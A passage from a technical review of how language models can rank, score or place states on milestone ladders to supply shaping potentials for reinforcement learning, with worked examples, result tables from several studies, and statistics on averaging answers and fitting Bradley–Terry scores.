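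Planning in subgoals was easier. Without a verifier, Claude Haiku reached every subgoal in all three of the larger tasks. The verifier made its plans worse in two of them, reducing the share of subgoals reached to 47% in Household and 75% in a Minecraft-like task. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that writing a whole plan at once is easier for some models than choosing one step at a time, which the verifier required. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably plan better at both levels.

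With the coarse abstraction, even a plan that covered only one of the four or five subgoals also made Q-learning faster than no shaping, although complete plans helped much more. Incomplete plans in basic actions didn't help, probably because such a plan covers only a few state–action pairs, which the agent may seldom visit, whereas a subgoal such as "holding the key" raises the potential of every state in which it is true.

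Only the fine version adds an exact difference. In the experiments, this is Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which compares the current state-action pair with the previous one instead of the next. If the final potential is zero, the discounted terms cancel as before and leave only the potential of the previous pair, which the agent can no longer change.

The coarse version, as written, uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), although training used γ = 0.99. As the previous section showed, leaving out γ adds Φ(s) to the value of waiting forever, and the potentials here are large. After four of Household's five subgoals, waiting forever has a value of 0 instead of −4. If reaching the goal raises the count to five, entering it gives a reward of 1 from the difference and 1 from the task, so the agent still enters. But if the code sets the goal's potential to zero, as exact shaping requires, entering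 gives 1 − 4 = −3, and the agent does better to wait. Even when the count rises to five, each subgoal gives as much reward as the task itself, so the agent may reach the goal later in order to complete the early subgoals sooner. The faster learning in these experiments is therefore evidence that counting subgoals is a useful guide, but not that exact shaping with the same potential would do equally well.

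### Ordering the states of a recorded dataset

*STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded episodes and can't try anything new. It uses a language model to sort all the states of a task into an ordered list of groups. The model receives a map in the prompt and lists a sequence of subtasks with the cells that belong to each, so a single answer provides both the groups and their order.

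The appendix to *STO-RL* includes the answers. For the four-room grid, ChatGPT 5.0 divided the 104 cells into three groups: the start room (25 cells), the two side rooms and the doorways (54), and the goal room (25). Grouping the two side rooms is sensible here, since the agent can reach the goal through either.

The answer for CliffWalking, where the agent must walk along the edge of a cliff, was less useful. It put 35 of the 38 safe cells into one group, so most of the shortest path lies inside that group, where the grouping gives the agent no direction. It also listed one cell in two groups, contrary to the prompt's instructions. A short program can catch such errors by checking that every cell appears exactly once.

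The potential of a state in group k at time step t is

Φ = −(t/T)(1/k),

where T is the maximum length of an episode. A later group has a smaller 1/k and so a higher potential. The factor t/T is there to discourage delay. With the simpler potential −1/k, staying in a group would earn −(1 − γ)Φ, which is positive when Φ is negative, so the agent would receive a small reward for standing still. With the time factor, staying earns (t − γ(t + 1))/(Tk), which is negative at every step if γ is greater than (T − 1)/T. Gu and colleagues chose their discount factors accordingly, for example 0.991 for T = 100. The penalty is still the same in every direction. (Because the potential depends on time, it is a fixed function only if the time step counts as part of the state.)

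The goal's potential isn't zero, so shaping leaves a term that depends on the episode's length. For the shortest path through the four rooms, which takes 20 steps, this term is about −0.06, compared with a discounted task reward of about 0.84. In these tasks the term favours shorter successful routes, as the task reward does, so it probably did no harm.

On the two grid tasks, every method found the shortest path, and STO-RL needed fewer training iterations than the others. Two mazes in which the agent pushes a ball were harder. Their groups consisted of cells one metre wide and did not account for the ball's velocity, so a ball rolling towards the goal had the same k as one rolling away. The table shows how often each method reached the goal in 100 trials.

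| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, the same learner without shaping | 24% | 17% |
| HIQL, which learns its own subgoals | 47% | 38% |
| GC-BC, which imitates the data and gets the model's subgoals | 21% | 58% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

The gains over the unshaped learner are far larger than chance variation between trials would explain, but the gap between 55% and 58% is not. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the groups from that of the time penalty, which would discourage delay even without a language model.

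The medium maze shows that the order doesn't have to be perfect. ChatGPT 5.0 placed a dead end in the upper right third in its order of four groups. The direct route to the goal goes from the second group straight to the fourth, but an agent that turns into the dead end first earns a positive shaping term for it. The agent loses this reward when it leaves, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't make the detour worthwhile. Gu and colleagues also tried groups from Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max in this maze. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake, but the agents still reached competitive success rates.

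### Progress within a group

Designers can restore direction inside a group without asking the model about more states. In PRM4RL (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*), GPT-4o writes a program that computes the potential. Given a description of the task and its state variables, GPT-4o lists the subtasks and writes one function that returns the current subtask and another that returns overall progress, including progress within the subtask. This takes one interaction, and the system needs no captions because the program reads the state variables directly.

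For the key-and-door task, such a program might give every state without the key a potential of 0.1 + 0.3 × (1 − x/10), where x is the number of steps to the key, at most 10. A state five steps from the key then has a potential of 0.25. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward from there is 0.99 × 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.027 for a step towards the key and −0.032 for a step away. If the whole group had a single score of 0.1, the shaping reward would be −0.001 for both steps.

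PRM4RL adds the exact discounted difference to a reward for success. The researchers tested it on simulated robot arms with five training runs per task. On two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. One of those methods, a version of the earlier system ELLM, comes close to testing how much coarse groups hurt learning. It received the same subtask descriptions and used the same function to detect the current subtask, but it rewarded the arm only for completing subtasks, and it learned much more slowly. In another run, the researchers used the raw progress value as a bonus. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising, much as in the example of waiting beside the open door.

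This approach depends on state variables with a clear meaning, such as the position of the peg, which a robot that has only a camera image doesn't provide. Errors also spread further than in a list of scores, where a wrong score affects one group. A line of code that measures the distance to the wrong object, for example, can point the agent in the wrong direction throughout a subtask.

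## Should the model give rankings, progress scores or milestones?

After choosing the states and how to describe them, the designer decides what to ask the model. Models are usually more reliable when they compare two states than when they score one, but a comparison doesn't produce a number. The best recent models place a state on a list of milestones, which does produce a number, almost as accurately as they compare two states.

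The table shows four ways of asking about the key-and-door task.

| Form | Short prompt | Possible answer | How it becomes a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | "The agent holds the key. The door is locked. From 0 to 5, how far has the task advanced?" | 2 | Divide by 5, which gives 0.4 |
| Pairwise preference | "A: the agent holds the key. B: the door is open. Which state has made more progress?" | B | Fit scores to many such answers |
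| Shuffled set | "Sort these states from least to most progress. A: key held. B: door open. C: no key." | C, A, B | Space the ranks evenly, which gives 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Milestone placement | "M0: not started. M1: key held. M2: door open. M3: goal reached. Which one fits the current state?" | M1 | Look up the number attached to M1, for example 0.4 |

### Direct scores

A direct score takes one call per state and needs almost no further processing. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) used a very short prompt to ask the model how much an image of a robot arm achieved the task, on a scale from 0 to 5. For tasks described in text, the model wrote an analysis of the state before scoring it.

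A whole-number scale from 0 to 5 allows only six different potentials. A finer scale doesn't always help, because many models use only a few of its values. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian et al., 2026) tested 14 models that read images. Each model received a demonstration of a robot task with the progress marked at every step, then estimated the percentage completed from a single image taken partway through the task. Some models' scores clustered at the extremes or at a few discrete values.

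The next table shows how well scores from five of these models matched the true order of the images. A rank correlation of 1 means the scores put the images in exactly the true order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Model | Demonstration in images | Demonstration in text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.32 | undefined |
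| Intern3.5-VL-14B | −0.22 | 0.10 |

The correlation is undefined if a model gives the same score to every image in a sequence. For shaping, a tie between two states has the same effect as a caption that leaves out the difference between them.

Models are especially likely to produce ties or errors when the change between states is small. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), a paper on robot progress models, attributes this to weak spatial and temporal reasoning in models that read images. Camera angle can also affect accuracy. In *ProgressLM*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rank correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.51 when the image came from a different viewpoint than the demonstration, while GPT-5's stayed at 0.89.

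Separate calls may also use different scales. Suppose the model scores "key held" at 0.5 in one call, counting the key as half the task, and "door open" at 0.4 in another, giving more weight to the walk that remains. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.14 for opening the door and 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 for waiting with the key. Each score is reasonable on its own, but together they favour waiting over opening the door. Storing the scores keeps the best policy unchanged but doesn't correct this.

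This problem was severe in 2024. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro score images from robot recordings one at a time. The rank correlation between the scores and the order in which the images were taken averaged −0.08, so the scores were useless for ordering the images. When the model scored all the images from a recording in one call, the correlation was 0.74. GPT-5's 0.89 in the table above also came from scoring single images, but the prompt included a demonstration with marked progress, which gave every call the same reference points. The newer model and the reference points probably both helped.

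Some designers let the model decline to answer, which avoids forced guesses but can leave states without a potential. When *ProgressLM* allowed this and gave the demonstration as a series of images, Intern3.5-VL-38B declined to score 37% of the images it could have judged.

### Pairwise preferences

A comparison avoids the problem of scale because both states are in the same prompt. The model only has to judge whether an open door is better than holding the key, not whether holding the key is worth 0.4 or 0.5. Klissarov and colleagues' prompts for text tasks also allowed the answer "None" when two states were equally good.

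They tested comparisons against direct scores in four settings: the MiniWob-Hard web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Llama 3 judged the text and PaliGemma, a small open model, judged the images. The agents' only reward came from these judgements. Only comparisons worked in all four settings. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, which are short and vary little, but much worse in NetHack.

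The experiment also favoured preferences in a way unrelated to the question. The agents received the model's direct scores unchanged, whereas the preferences first went through a network trained on all the answers. Such training averages out some of the noise, so part of the advantage may come from the network. For the robot images, the preference prompt asked whether each of the two images, in turn, satisfied the task, rather than asking the model to compare them.

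In Wordle, Klissarov and colleagues found that the learned scores correlated almost perfectly with the values of a near-optimal player. This is promising for shaping because the true values are the most favourable potential. But they used the scores as the reward itself and never tested them as a potential.

Changing the question doesn't help if the model can't interpret the state. On one of the robot tasks, PaliGemma's preferences led to a success rate of only 15%. Training it to caption about 100 images of the task, using captions written by GPT-4o, was enough for a large improvement.

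Zhang and colleagues did use exact shaping in their 2024 study, which compared potentials from code, preferences and suggested goals. They didn't tell the model which task the agent had to learn, so that the same potential could serve many tasks. The model judged captions of five-step stretches of recorded behaviour using its general understanding of the environment. Each of the three methods turned the model's answers into a number differently.

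- **Code.** The model wrote a function that computed the potential from the agent's observations, and revised it over 20 rounds after seeing its output on recorded behaviour.
- **Preferences.** The model chose the better of two stretches, and a network learned potentials whose sums over each stretch predicted the choices. If the model refused to choose, the training pulled the two sums together.
- **Goals.** The model suggested goals for recorded stretches. During training, the system found the three recorded stretches most similar to the agent's recent behaviour. The potential was the highest similarity between the text describing that behaviour and one of their goals.

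All three generally sped up learning compared with standard exploration bonuses on large grid maps, including in tasks with an object type and a colour that were missing from the recorded data. In Crafter, a survival game with image observations, the researchers couldn't use code, but preferences and goals still helped in most tasks.

The methods differed more when the language model was weak. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 hurt the code most. Llama 2 7B couldn't write valid code, but agents trained with its preferences did only slightly worse than those trained with the GPT models' preferences. Making a comparison seems easier for a model than writing a program. These models are now old, and current ones write much better code, as the PRM4RL results in the previous section suggest. The study also didn't test direct scores, so it can't show whether preferences make a better potential than scores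 do.

### An order without distances

If the model's answers never conflict, comparisons give only the order of the states. Suppose it always prefers "door open" to "key held" and "key held" to "no key". The potentials 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 fit these answers, but so do 0.1, 0.11 and 0.7. With the second set, picking up the key earns 0.9 × 0.11 − 0.1 = −0.001 and waiting earns −0.01. Picking up the key is still better, but by so little that a noisy learner could miss it. Designers usually estimate the gaps between potentials by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each state so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the language model prefers one state to the other.

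Another way is to ask the model how much progress lies between two states. The reward model in *Robo-Dopamine* estimates these changes, which the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) calls hops. A positive hop is a fraction of the remaining distance, and a negative hop is a fraction of the progress already made, so the running total stays between 0 and 1. For example, a hop of 0.5 from a potential of 0.4 leads to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

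Adding up hops along the agent's route can give the same state different potentials. Say the agent moves from a state with potential 0.4 to one with 0.7, then undoes the move. If the model estimates the second hop as −0.5, the total falls to 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 instead of 0.4. The designer can avoid this by measuring every state from the same reference state.

### Judging a shuffled set

A model can also judge many states in one call, which puts them all on the same scale. *STO-RL*, discussed in the previous section, did this for grid tasks by having a model sort all the cells into ordered groups.

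Ma and colleagues applied the idea to video. They took 30 frames from each recording, shuffled them and asked the model what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. The model wrote the percentages one after another, so each could depend on the earlier ones. *ROVER* (2025), a later paper on video reasoning, reproduces their prompt, in which they warn the model that the robot may move away from its goal and ask for negative percentages for frames that are worse than the start.

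The researchers shuffled the frames because models that saw them in order tended to give steadily rising scores whatever happened. A robot that dropped an object and never picked it up would still appear to approach 100%. Without shuffling, the rank correlations between score and time looked much the same for successful and failed attempts. With shuffling, they were high for most successes and spread widely for failures. Even so, a test that counted an attempt as successful if its correlation exceeded 0.5 was right only 71% of the time, on data where about half the attempts succeeded.

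If all the frames of a recording are shuffled, a drawer opening may look the same as a drawer closing. Ma and colleagues therefore always showed the model the first frame and identified it as the start.

Longer tasks were much harder. On 250 two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, the median correlation was 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one other recording of the same task, labelled with the correct percentages. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, so newer ones may depend less on such examples.

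The researchers also used the score differences to decide which recorded actions a robot should imitate most closely. Compared with ordinary imitation, the success rate rose on four of seven tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. The two tasks where it fell had the lowest correlations (0.09 and 0.19), and their camera views didn't show progress clearly. With only ten trials per task, the difference on any one task could easily be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that designers should check the order of the scores before using them.

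Scores can also rise with time outside video if a caption contains the step number or the history gets longer with every action. Networks trained on successful demonstrations learn this bias directly if each frame's label is its position in the recording. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, several newer methods counter this with training data in which progress stalls or falls. One of them, World Value Models, repeats or reverses some frames and adjusts the labels to match.

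If the model only ranks the states, the designer still has to choose the distances between their potentials, and even spacing makes those distances depend on which other states are in the set. With the three states in the first table, "key held" has a potential of 0.5 and "door open" has 1, so opening the door earns 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45 more shaping reward than waiting. If the designer splits "no key" into eight positions, the set has ten states, the potential of "key held" rises to 8/9, and the difference shrinks to 0.1.

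Separate batches have the same problem as separate direct scores, because 50% in one batch may not mean the same as 50% in another. Including a few of the same states in every batch lets the designer align the scores across batches.

### Milestones and the World Potential Model

A fixed list of milestones gives every call the same reference points. In *World Potential Model* (October 2026), Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on language-model agents in two text-based simulations. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as cleaning a cup and putting it away, and ScienceWorld has elementary-school science experiments.

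For each task, a model first wrote an ordered list of milestones from the task description and one successful expert trajectory. The prompt specified 4 to 10 intermediate milestones, plus one for the start and one for completion. Each had to describe a state that a reader could verify, not a step in the expert's route. The model also gave each milestone a number from 0 to 1. In the published example, seeing the cup is 0.10, picking it up is 0.25 and reaching the sink with it is 0.40.

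From then on the ladder stayed fixed. To score a new state, the model was given the task, the ladder and the agent's history, and chose the milestone that best matched the agent's progress. That milestone's number became the state's potential. With γ = 0.99, carrying the cup to the sink gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.146 on arrival. The numbers are still a model's estimates, but the model writes them all in one answer, so they share a scale.

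Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on both placement and pairwise comparison. The correct answers came from the simulations. In ALFWorld, a planner counted the remaining steps, and in ScienceWorld, the built-in task score gave credit for completed subgoals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Pairs, ALFWorld | Pairs, ScienceWorld | Milestones, ALFWorld | Milestones, ScienceWorld |
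|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 92.7 | 97.3 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.3 | 96.7 | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.3 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 90.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.7 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 70.0 |

The models averaged 92.5% accuracy when comparing pairs of states and 74.7% when placing states among milestones. This is about the milestone accuracy we would expect from the pairwise accuracy, because placing a state involves several comparisons. If it takes three or four, and each is right 92.5% of the time independently of the others, all of them are right 73% to 79% of the time. The two smallest models are much worse at placement than at comparison, but Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B is only two percentage points worse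 in ALFWorld.

The pairs were also easier than those a designer would meet in practice. In ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues left out pairs whose progress differed by 0.12 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, because the planner's ordering of those pairs was unreliable. They don't report separate results for pairs in which the agent with the longer history had made less progress, so part of the accuracy may come from the models treating a longer history as a sign of progress.

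For milestones, the paper reports only how often the model's answer matched exactly, not how far off the wrong answers were. The size of the errors matters more for shaping, because choosing a neighbouring milestone changes the potential slightly, while mistaking the start for the last milestone could send the agent in the wrong direction.

The researchers then trained three small language models on the tasks, using potentials from Qwen3-VL-32B. They compared this with ordinary GRPO, in which the reward depended only on whether each attempt succeeded. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

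| Agent and environment | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with potentials | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ALFWorld | 10.93 | 53.90 | 60.50 | 6.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ScienceWorld | 8.59 | 51.56 | 55.39 | 3.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 15.62 | 68.70 | 72.10 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 13.28 | 66.40 | 74.73 | 8.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 22.65 | 48.43 | 53.64 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 19.53 | 42.96 | 46.09 | 3.13 |

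Success rose in all six settings, by an average of 5.08 points. The potentials helped even though the model that supplied them had misplaced 13% of the ALFWorld states and 30% of the ScienceWorld states in the earlier test. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so each of the smaller gains is uncertain, but six gains out of six are unlikely to be chance.

It's less clear that the potentials caused the whole gain. Ordinary GRPO gave every action in an attempt the same credit, while the new method gave each action its own credit, based on the rewards that followed it. That change alone could help, and the experiment didn't test it without potentials. The new method also used a successful expert trajectory for every training task, which ordinary GRPO did not. A designer who has such trajectories could also train the agent to imitate them.

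Zhao and colleagues gave up policy invariance by mismatching the discount factors, but this probably did little harm here. Success earned a reward of 10, which was still worth about 1.7 after discounting if it came on the last of the 30 allowed steps. By my calculation from their settings, the potentials could add at most about 0.9 to the return of a failed attempt that used all 30 steps.

A milestone ladder based on one trajectory may not fit other routes. If the key-and-door task has a side door, an agent that heads for it never picks up the key and stays at M0 until it reaches the goal. Milestones also measure what the agent has done, which can differ from its prospects. An agent that picks up the key and then falls into a pit with no exit still matches "key held", though its true value is now zero. Comparisons have the same problem if the model is asked which agent "has made more progress".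 For a potential, it is better to ask which state is closer to the goal and to mention dead ends.

Placement can also be a first step towards a finer score. One prompt in *ProgressLM* had the model find the closest step in the demonstration and then estimate whether the image came before or after it. When the demonstration consisted of images, this raised the rank correlation for Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 0.42 to 0.72. The correlation for GPT-5 was already high and hardly changed, while that for Intern3.5-VL-38B fell from 0.57 to 0.26. The method therefore needs testing on the model that will use it.

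### Which form suits which task

For a task with at most a few dozen abstract states, the natural choice is to have the model judge them all in one call. The call includes every alternative, and the designer can repeat it with the states in a different order to see which positions are stable. This also suits recorded video, if the frames are shuffled and the prompt identifies which one came first in the recording.

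Milestones suit long tasks whose subgoals are easy to name and check, such as household chores, office work or the key-and-door task with many rooms. They also work for unanticipated states, because the model can place a new state with one call, and its potential is on the same scale as the others. They need a reasonably capable model, since the two 7-billion-parameter models in the test above misplaced between 37% and 52% of the states.

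Pairwise preferences are the safer choice for small models and for tasks without clear subgoals, such as moving a robot arm smoothly towards a handle. But they require the most work after the model has answered, because the designer has to fit numerical scores to the preferences and usually train a network to predict scores for new states.

Direct scores are best kept for quick trials with a strong model, or for tasks where a rough potential is enough. Describing in the prompt what scores of 0, 50 and 100 would look like gives separate calls a common scale, but it also makes the task close to milestone placement. Before training, the designer can quickly test any of these forms on 20 or 30 states whose order is known, which can reveal ties, reversed pairs and scores that only track elapsed time.

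## How are repeated and conflicting answers combined into one number?

A potential assigns one number to each state, so the designer has to combine the model's varying answers. The designer can average progress scores, and the usual method for preferences is to fit a Bradley–Terry model. Both methods reduce random errors, but they don't remove an error that the model makes every time, such as favouring whichever state comes first in the prompt, unless the designer varies the question so that the error produces conflicting answers.

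### Averaging progress scores

Suppose the model scores "key held" five times and returns 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, where the 0.9 comes from misreading the caption. The mean is 0.5 and the median is 0.4.

To see what averaging achieves, write each answer as

yᵢ = v + b + eᵢ,

where v is the score that a perfect judge would give, b is an error that occurs every time, and eᵢ is a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The mean of k answers is v + b + (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k. If the random errors are independent, their variances add up, so the sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k, or a standard deviation of σ/√k. Four answers therefore halve the random error, and it takes a hundred to reduce it to a tenth. The constant error b stays as it was.

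A value of b that is the same for every state does little harm, because it changes each shaping term by only −(1 − γ)b, but b matters when it differs between states. The table assumes two neighbouring states whose true scores differ by 0.05, and bell-shaped random errors with σ = 0.1. In the last column, the model also underrates the more advanced state by 0.08 every time.

| Answers per state | Random error of the mean | Chance of the wrong order, no constant error | Chance of the wrong order, with constant error |
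|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 36% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24% | 66% |
| 16 | 0.025 | 8% | 80% |
| 64 | 0.0125 | 0.2% | 96% |

With a constant error of this size, more averaging makes the wrong order more likely. Part of b often comes from the wording of the prompt, so it's better to spread the repeats over several wordings than to repeat one. The part that changes with the wording then behaves like a random error, and averaging reduces it along with the other random errors.

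The median protects against occasional wild answers such as the 0.9 above. When errors are normally distributed, it needs about 57% more answers than the mean for the same precision. On a coarse scale it also produces ties between states, because the median of an odd number of answers is always one of the values on the scale.

### Reading the probabilities instead of repeating the call

One call is enough to calculate the average score that repeated calls would slowly approach, if the designer can read the probabilities from which the model samples its answer token. Here is an example on a scale from 0 to 5.

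| State | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Most likely answer | Median | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key held | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Door open | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

Dividing the weighted averages by 5 gives potentials of 0.40 and 0.52. With γ = 0.9, opening the door earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.068. If we use the most likely answer or the median instead, both states have a potential of 0.40, so opening the door earns −0.04, the same as waiting.

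*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these methods on pairs of chatbot responses for which people had chosen the better one. The model scored each response on its own, from 1 to 9. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

| Model and benchmark | Most likely answer | Median | Weighted average |
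|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9 | 73.9 | 81.5 |

Most of the difference came from ties. On RewardBench, Llama's most likely score was the same for both responses in 35% of the pairs, and the weighted average picked the better response in 69% of those. A scale from 1 to 99 raised the accuracy of Llama's median score to 76.5% but did not improve the accuracy of its most likely score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on probabilities usually beat single decoded answers.

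If the model explains itself before it scores, this method misses some of the uncertainty. The score probabilities reflect only what is still uncertain after that explanation, and a different explanation might have led to a different score. In the study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, asking for a brief explanation narrowed the distribution and lowered the accuracy of Llama's weighted average on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%. These were judgements of text, and a state that takes some working out, such as a maze, may still need the explanation. The designer then has to repeat the whole call to average over explanations.

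### From preferences to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each state i has a score uᵢ and that the language model prefers state i to state j with probability

P(i preferred to j) = 1/(1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as uᵢ increases relative to the other score. The designer looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

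For a pair that the designer compares with nothing else, the answer is a short formula. Suppose the model prefers "door open" to "key held" in m of n answers. Write d for the difference in their scores and p = 1/(1 + e^−d) for the predicted probability. The logarithm of the probability of these answers is

m log p + (n − m) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to d is m − np, so the maximum is where p = m/n. The predicted share must equal the observed share, and solving for d gives

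d = log(m/(n − m)),

the logarithm of the odds.

| Share of answers for "door open" | Score difference d |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | unbounded |

In the last row, every increase in d makes the answers slightly more probable, so the fit never settles. This happens whenever all the answers agree, including when there is only one. An unbounded potential would also violate the first condition for policy invariance. There are three common remedies:

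- **Add imaginary answers.** With half an answer added to each side, five out of five gives log(5.5/0.5) = 2.40 and ten out of ten gives 3.04.
- **Penalize large differences.** Subtracting d²/2 from the quantity to be maximized gives a difference of about 1.18 for five out of five.
- **Squash the scores.** If the scores pass through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1, no difference can exceed 2.

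The three remedies give different numbers for the same five answers, so when the model is consistent, the designer's choice of remedy largely determines the size of the gaps. The log-odds also measure how reliably the model tells two states apart, not how far apart they are. If a model is 99% sure that one step along a corridor is progress but only 60% sure that opening the door is, the corridor step gets a gap of 4.60 and opening the door gets 0.41.

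### Why the comparisons must link all the states

With more than two states, the best-fitting scores are those for which every state's predicted number of wins equals its number of wins in the data. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so the fit determines only the differences between scores, and the designer has to choose the zero point separately.

Score differences between groups of states are undetermined if no comparison links the groups. Suppose the designer compares positions without the key only with each other, and positions with the key only with each other. The fit then orders the positions within each group, but adding 10 to every score in the second group would not change the predictions for any of these comparisons. The reward for picking up the key, which takes the agent from the first group to the second, would therefore be arbitrary. To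 rule this out, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) assumes that a chain of comparisons connects every pair of items.

A finite answer requires an even stronger condition. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. If an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of every comparison, a unique finite fit exists exactly when one can follow the arrows from any state to any other. A perfect judge's answers in the key-and-door task fail this condition because "no key" never wins, so no arrow leaves it. The fit therefore depends more on the remedies for unanimous answers as the language model improves.

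Precision also depends on which pairs of states the model compares. Han and colleagues bound the error in the difference between two scores by treating the comparisons as an electrical circuit, in which each compared pair is a wire whose resistance is one divided by its number of comparisons. The first term of their bound grows with the square root of the resistance between the two states, and the second depends on how well connected the whole network is. Suppose a corridor has 21 positions and the model makes ten comparisons between each position and its neighbor. Each link has a resistance of 0.1, so the resistance between the two ends is 2. Ten direct comparisons between the ends add a parallel wire of resistance 0.1, which reduces the total to about 0.095 and shrinks the first term by a factor of about 4.6.

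In practice the gain would be smaller, because comparisons between distant states are usually unanimous, and unanimous answers give little information about the size of a gap. The agent also relies mainly on gaps between states one or two steps apart, which a chain of neighbouring comparisons measures directly. A few longer comparisons still help link regions that the neighbouring pairs connect poorly.

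### Potentials from noisy rankings

Lin and colleagues introduced this way of handling noisy answers in their 2024 study. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of consecutive states at random from the environment.
2. Describe the task and both states to a language model and ask which state ranks higher. In the published example, the question is whether the transition from the first state to the second is a good one.
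3. Train a network to give each state a score, using the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the answers.
4. Reward the agent at each step with the new state's score minus the old state's score.

The fourth step leaves out the discount factor, and there is no task reward. The results therefore show how well score differences can define a task, without measuring how well exact shaping speeds up learning.

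The tests covered three grid worlds and three simulated physics tasks. The agent walks to a goal in NoLock, first needs a key to open a door in Lock, and faces two locked doors in MultiLock. The researchers used 2,500, 3,500 and 6,000 pairs for the grids and 1,000 for each physics task. Four language models ranked the pairs. The table shows the share of 1,000 grid pairs that each model ranked correctly, followed by the share that the trained network ordered correctly.

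| Language model | NoLock | Lock | MultiLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69, then 0.77 | 0.54, then 0.55 | 0.58, then 0.66 |
| Mixtral | 0.76, then 0.89 | 0.65, then 0.74 | 0.60, then 0.66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.93, then 0.98 | 0.89, then 0.97 | 0.90, then 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0, then 1.0 | 0.98, then 0.98 | 0.99, then 0.99 |

The network was always at least as accurate as the answers it learned from, and usually more accurate. It has to give each state a single score that fits many answers, so isolated errors partly cancel out even with one query per pair.

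With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents that received score differences learned fastest and reached the highest returns in the grids. In Lock and MultiLock, they did at least as well as agents with a hand-written reward for reaching the goal. With rankings from the two weaker models, neither score differences nor the scores themselves worked in these two grids.

Results on the physics tasks were less clear. In Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, differences beat raw scores and roughly matched the hand-written reward. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to keep moving forwards, differences did slightly better with the two stronger language models, but raw scores did better with Mixtral and Llama-3 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt. They had asked the models to compare the hopper's speed, which led the weaker ones to favour moving faster over moving forwards.

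The kind of task may matter too. Hopper has no final state to approach. A raw score rewards the robot at every step for maintaining a good speed, whereas a difference rewards it only for reaching that speed. If the robot falls and the episode ends, it loses all its future rewards under raw scores. Under plain differences, it keeps most of what it has gained unless the model scores the fallen state low.

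### What more queries added

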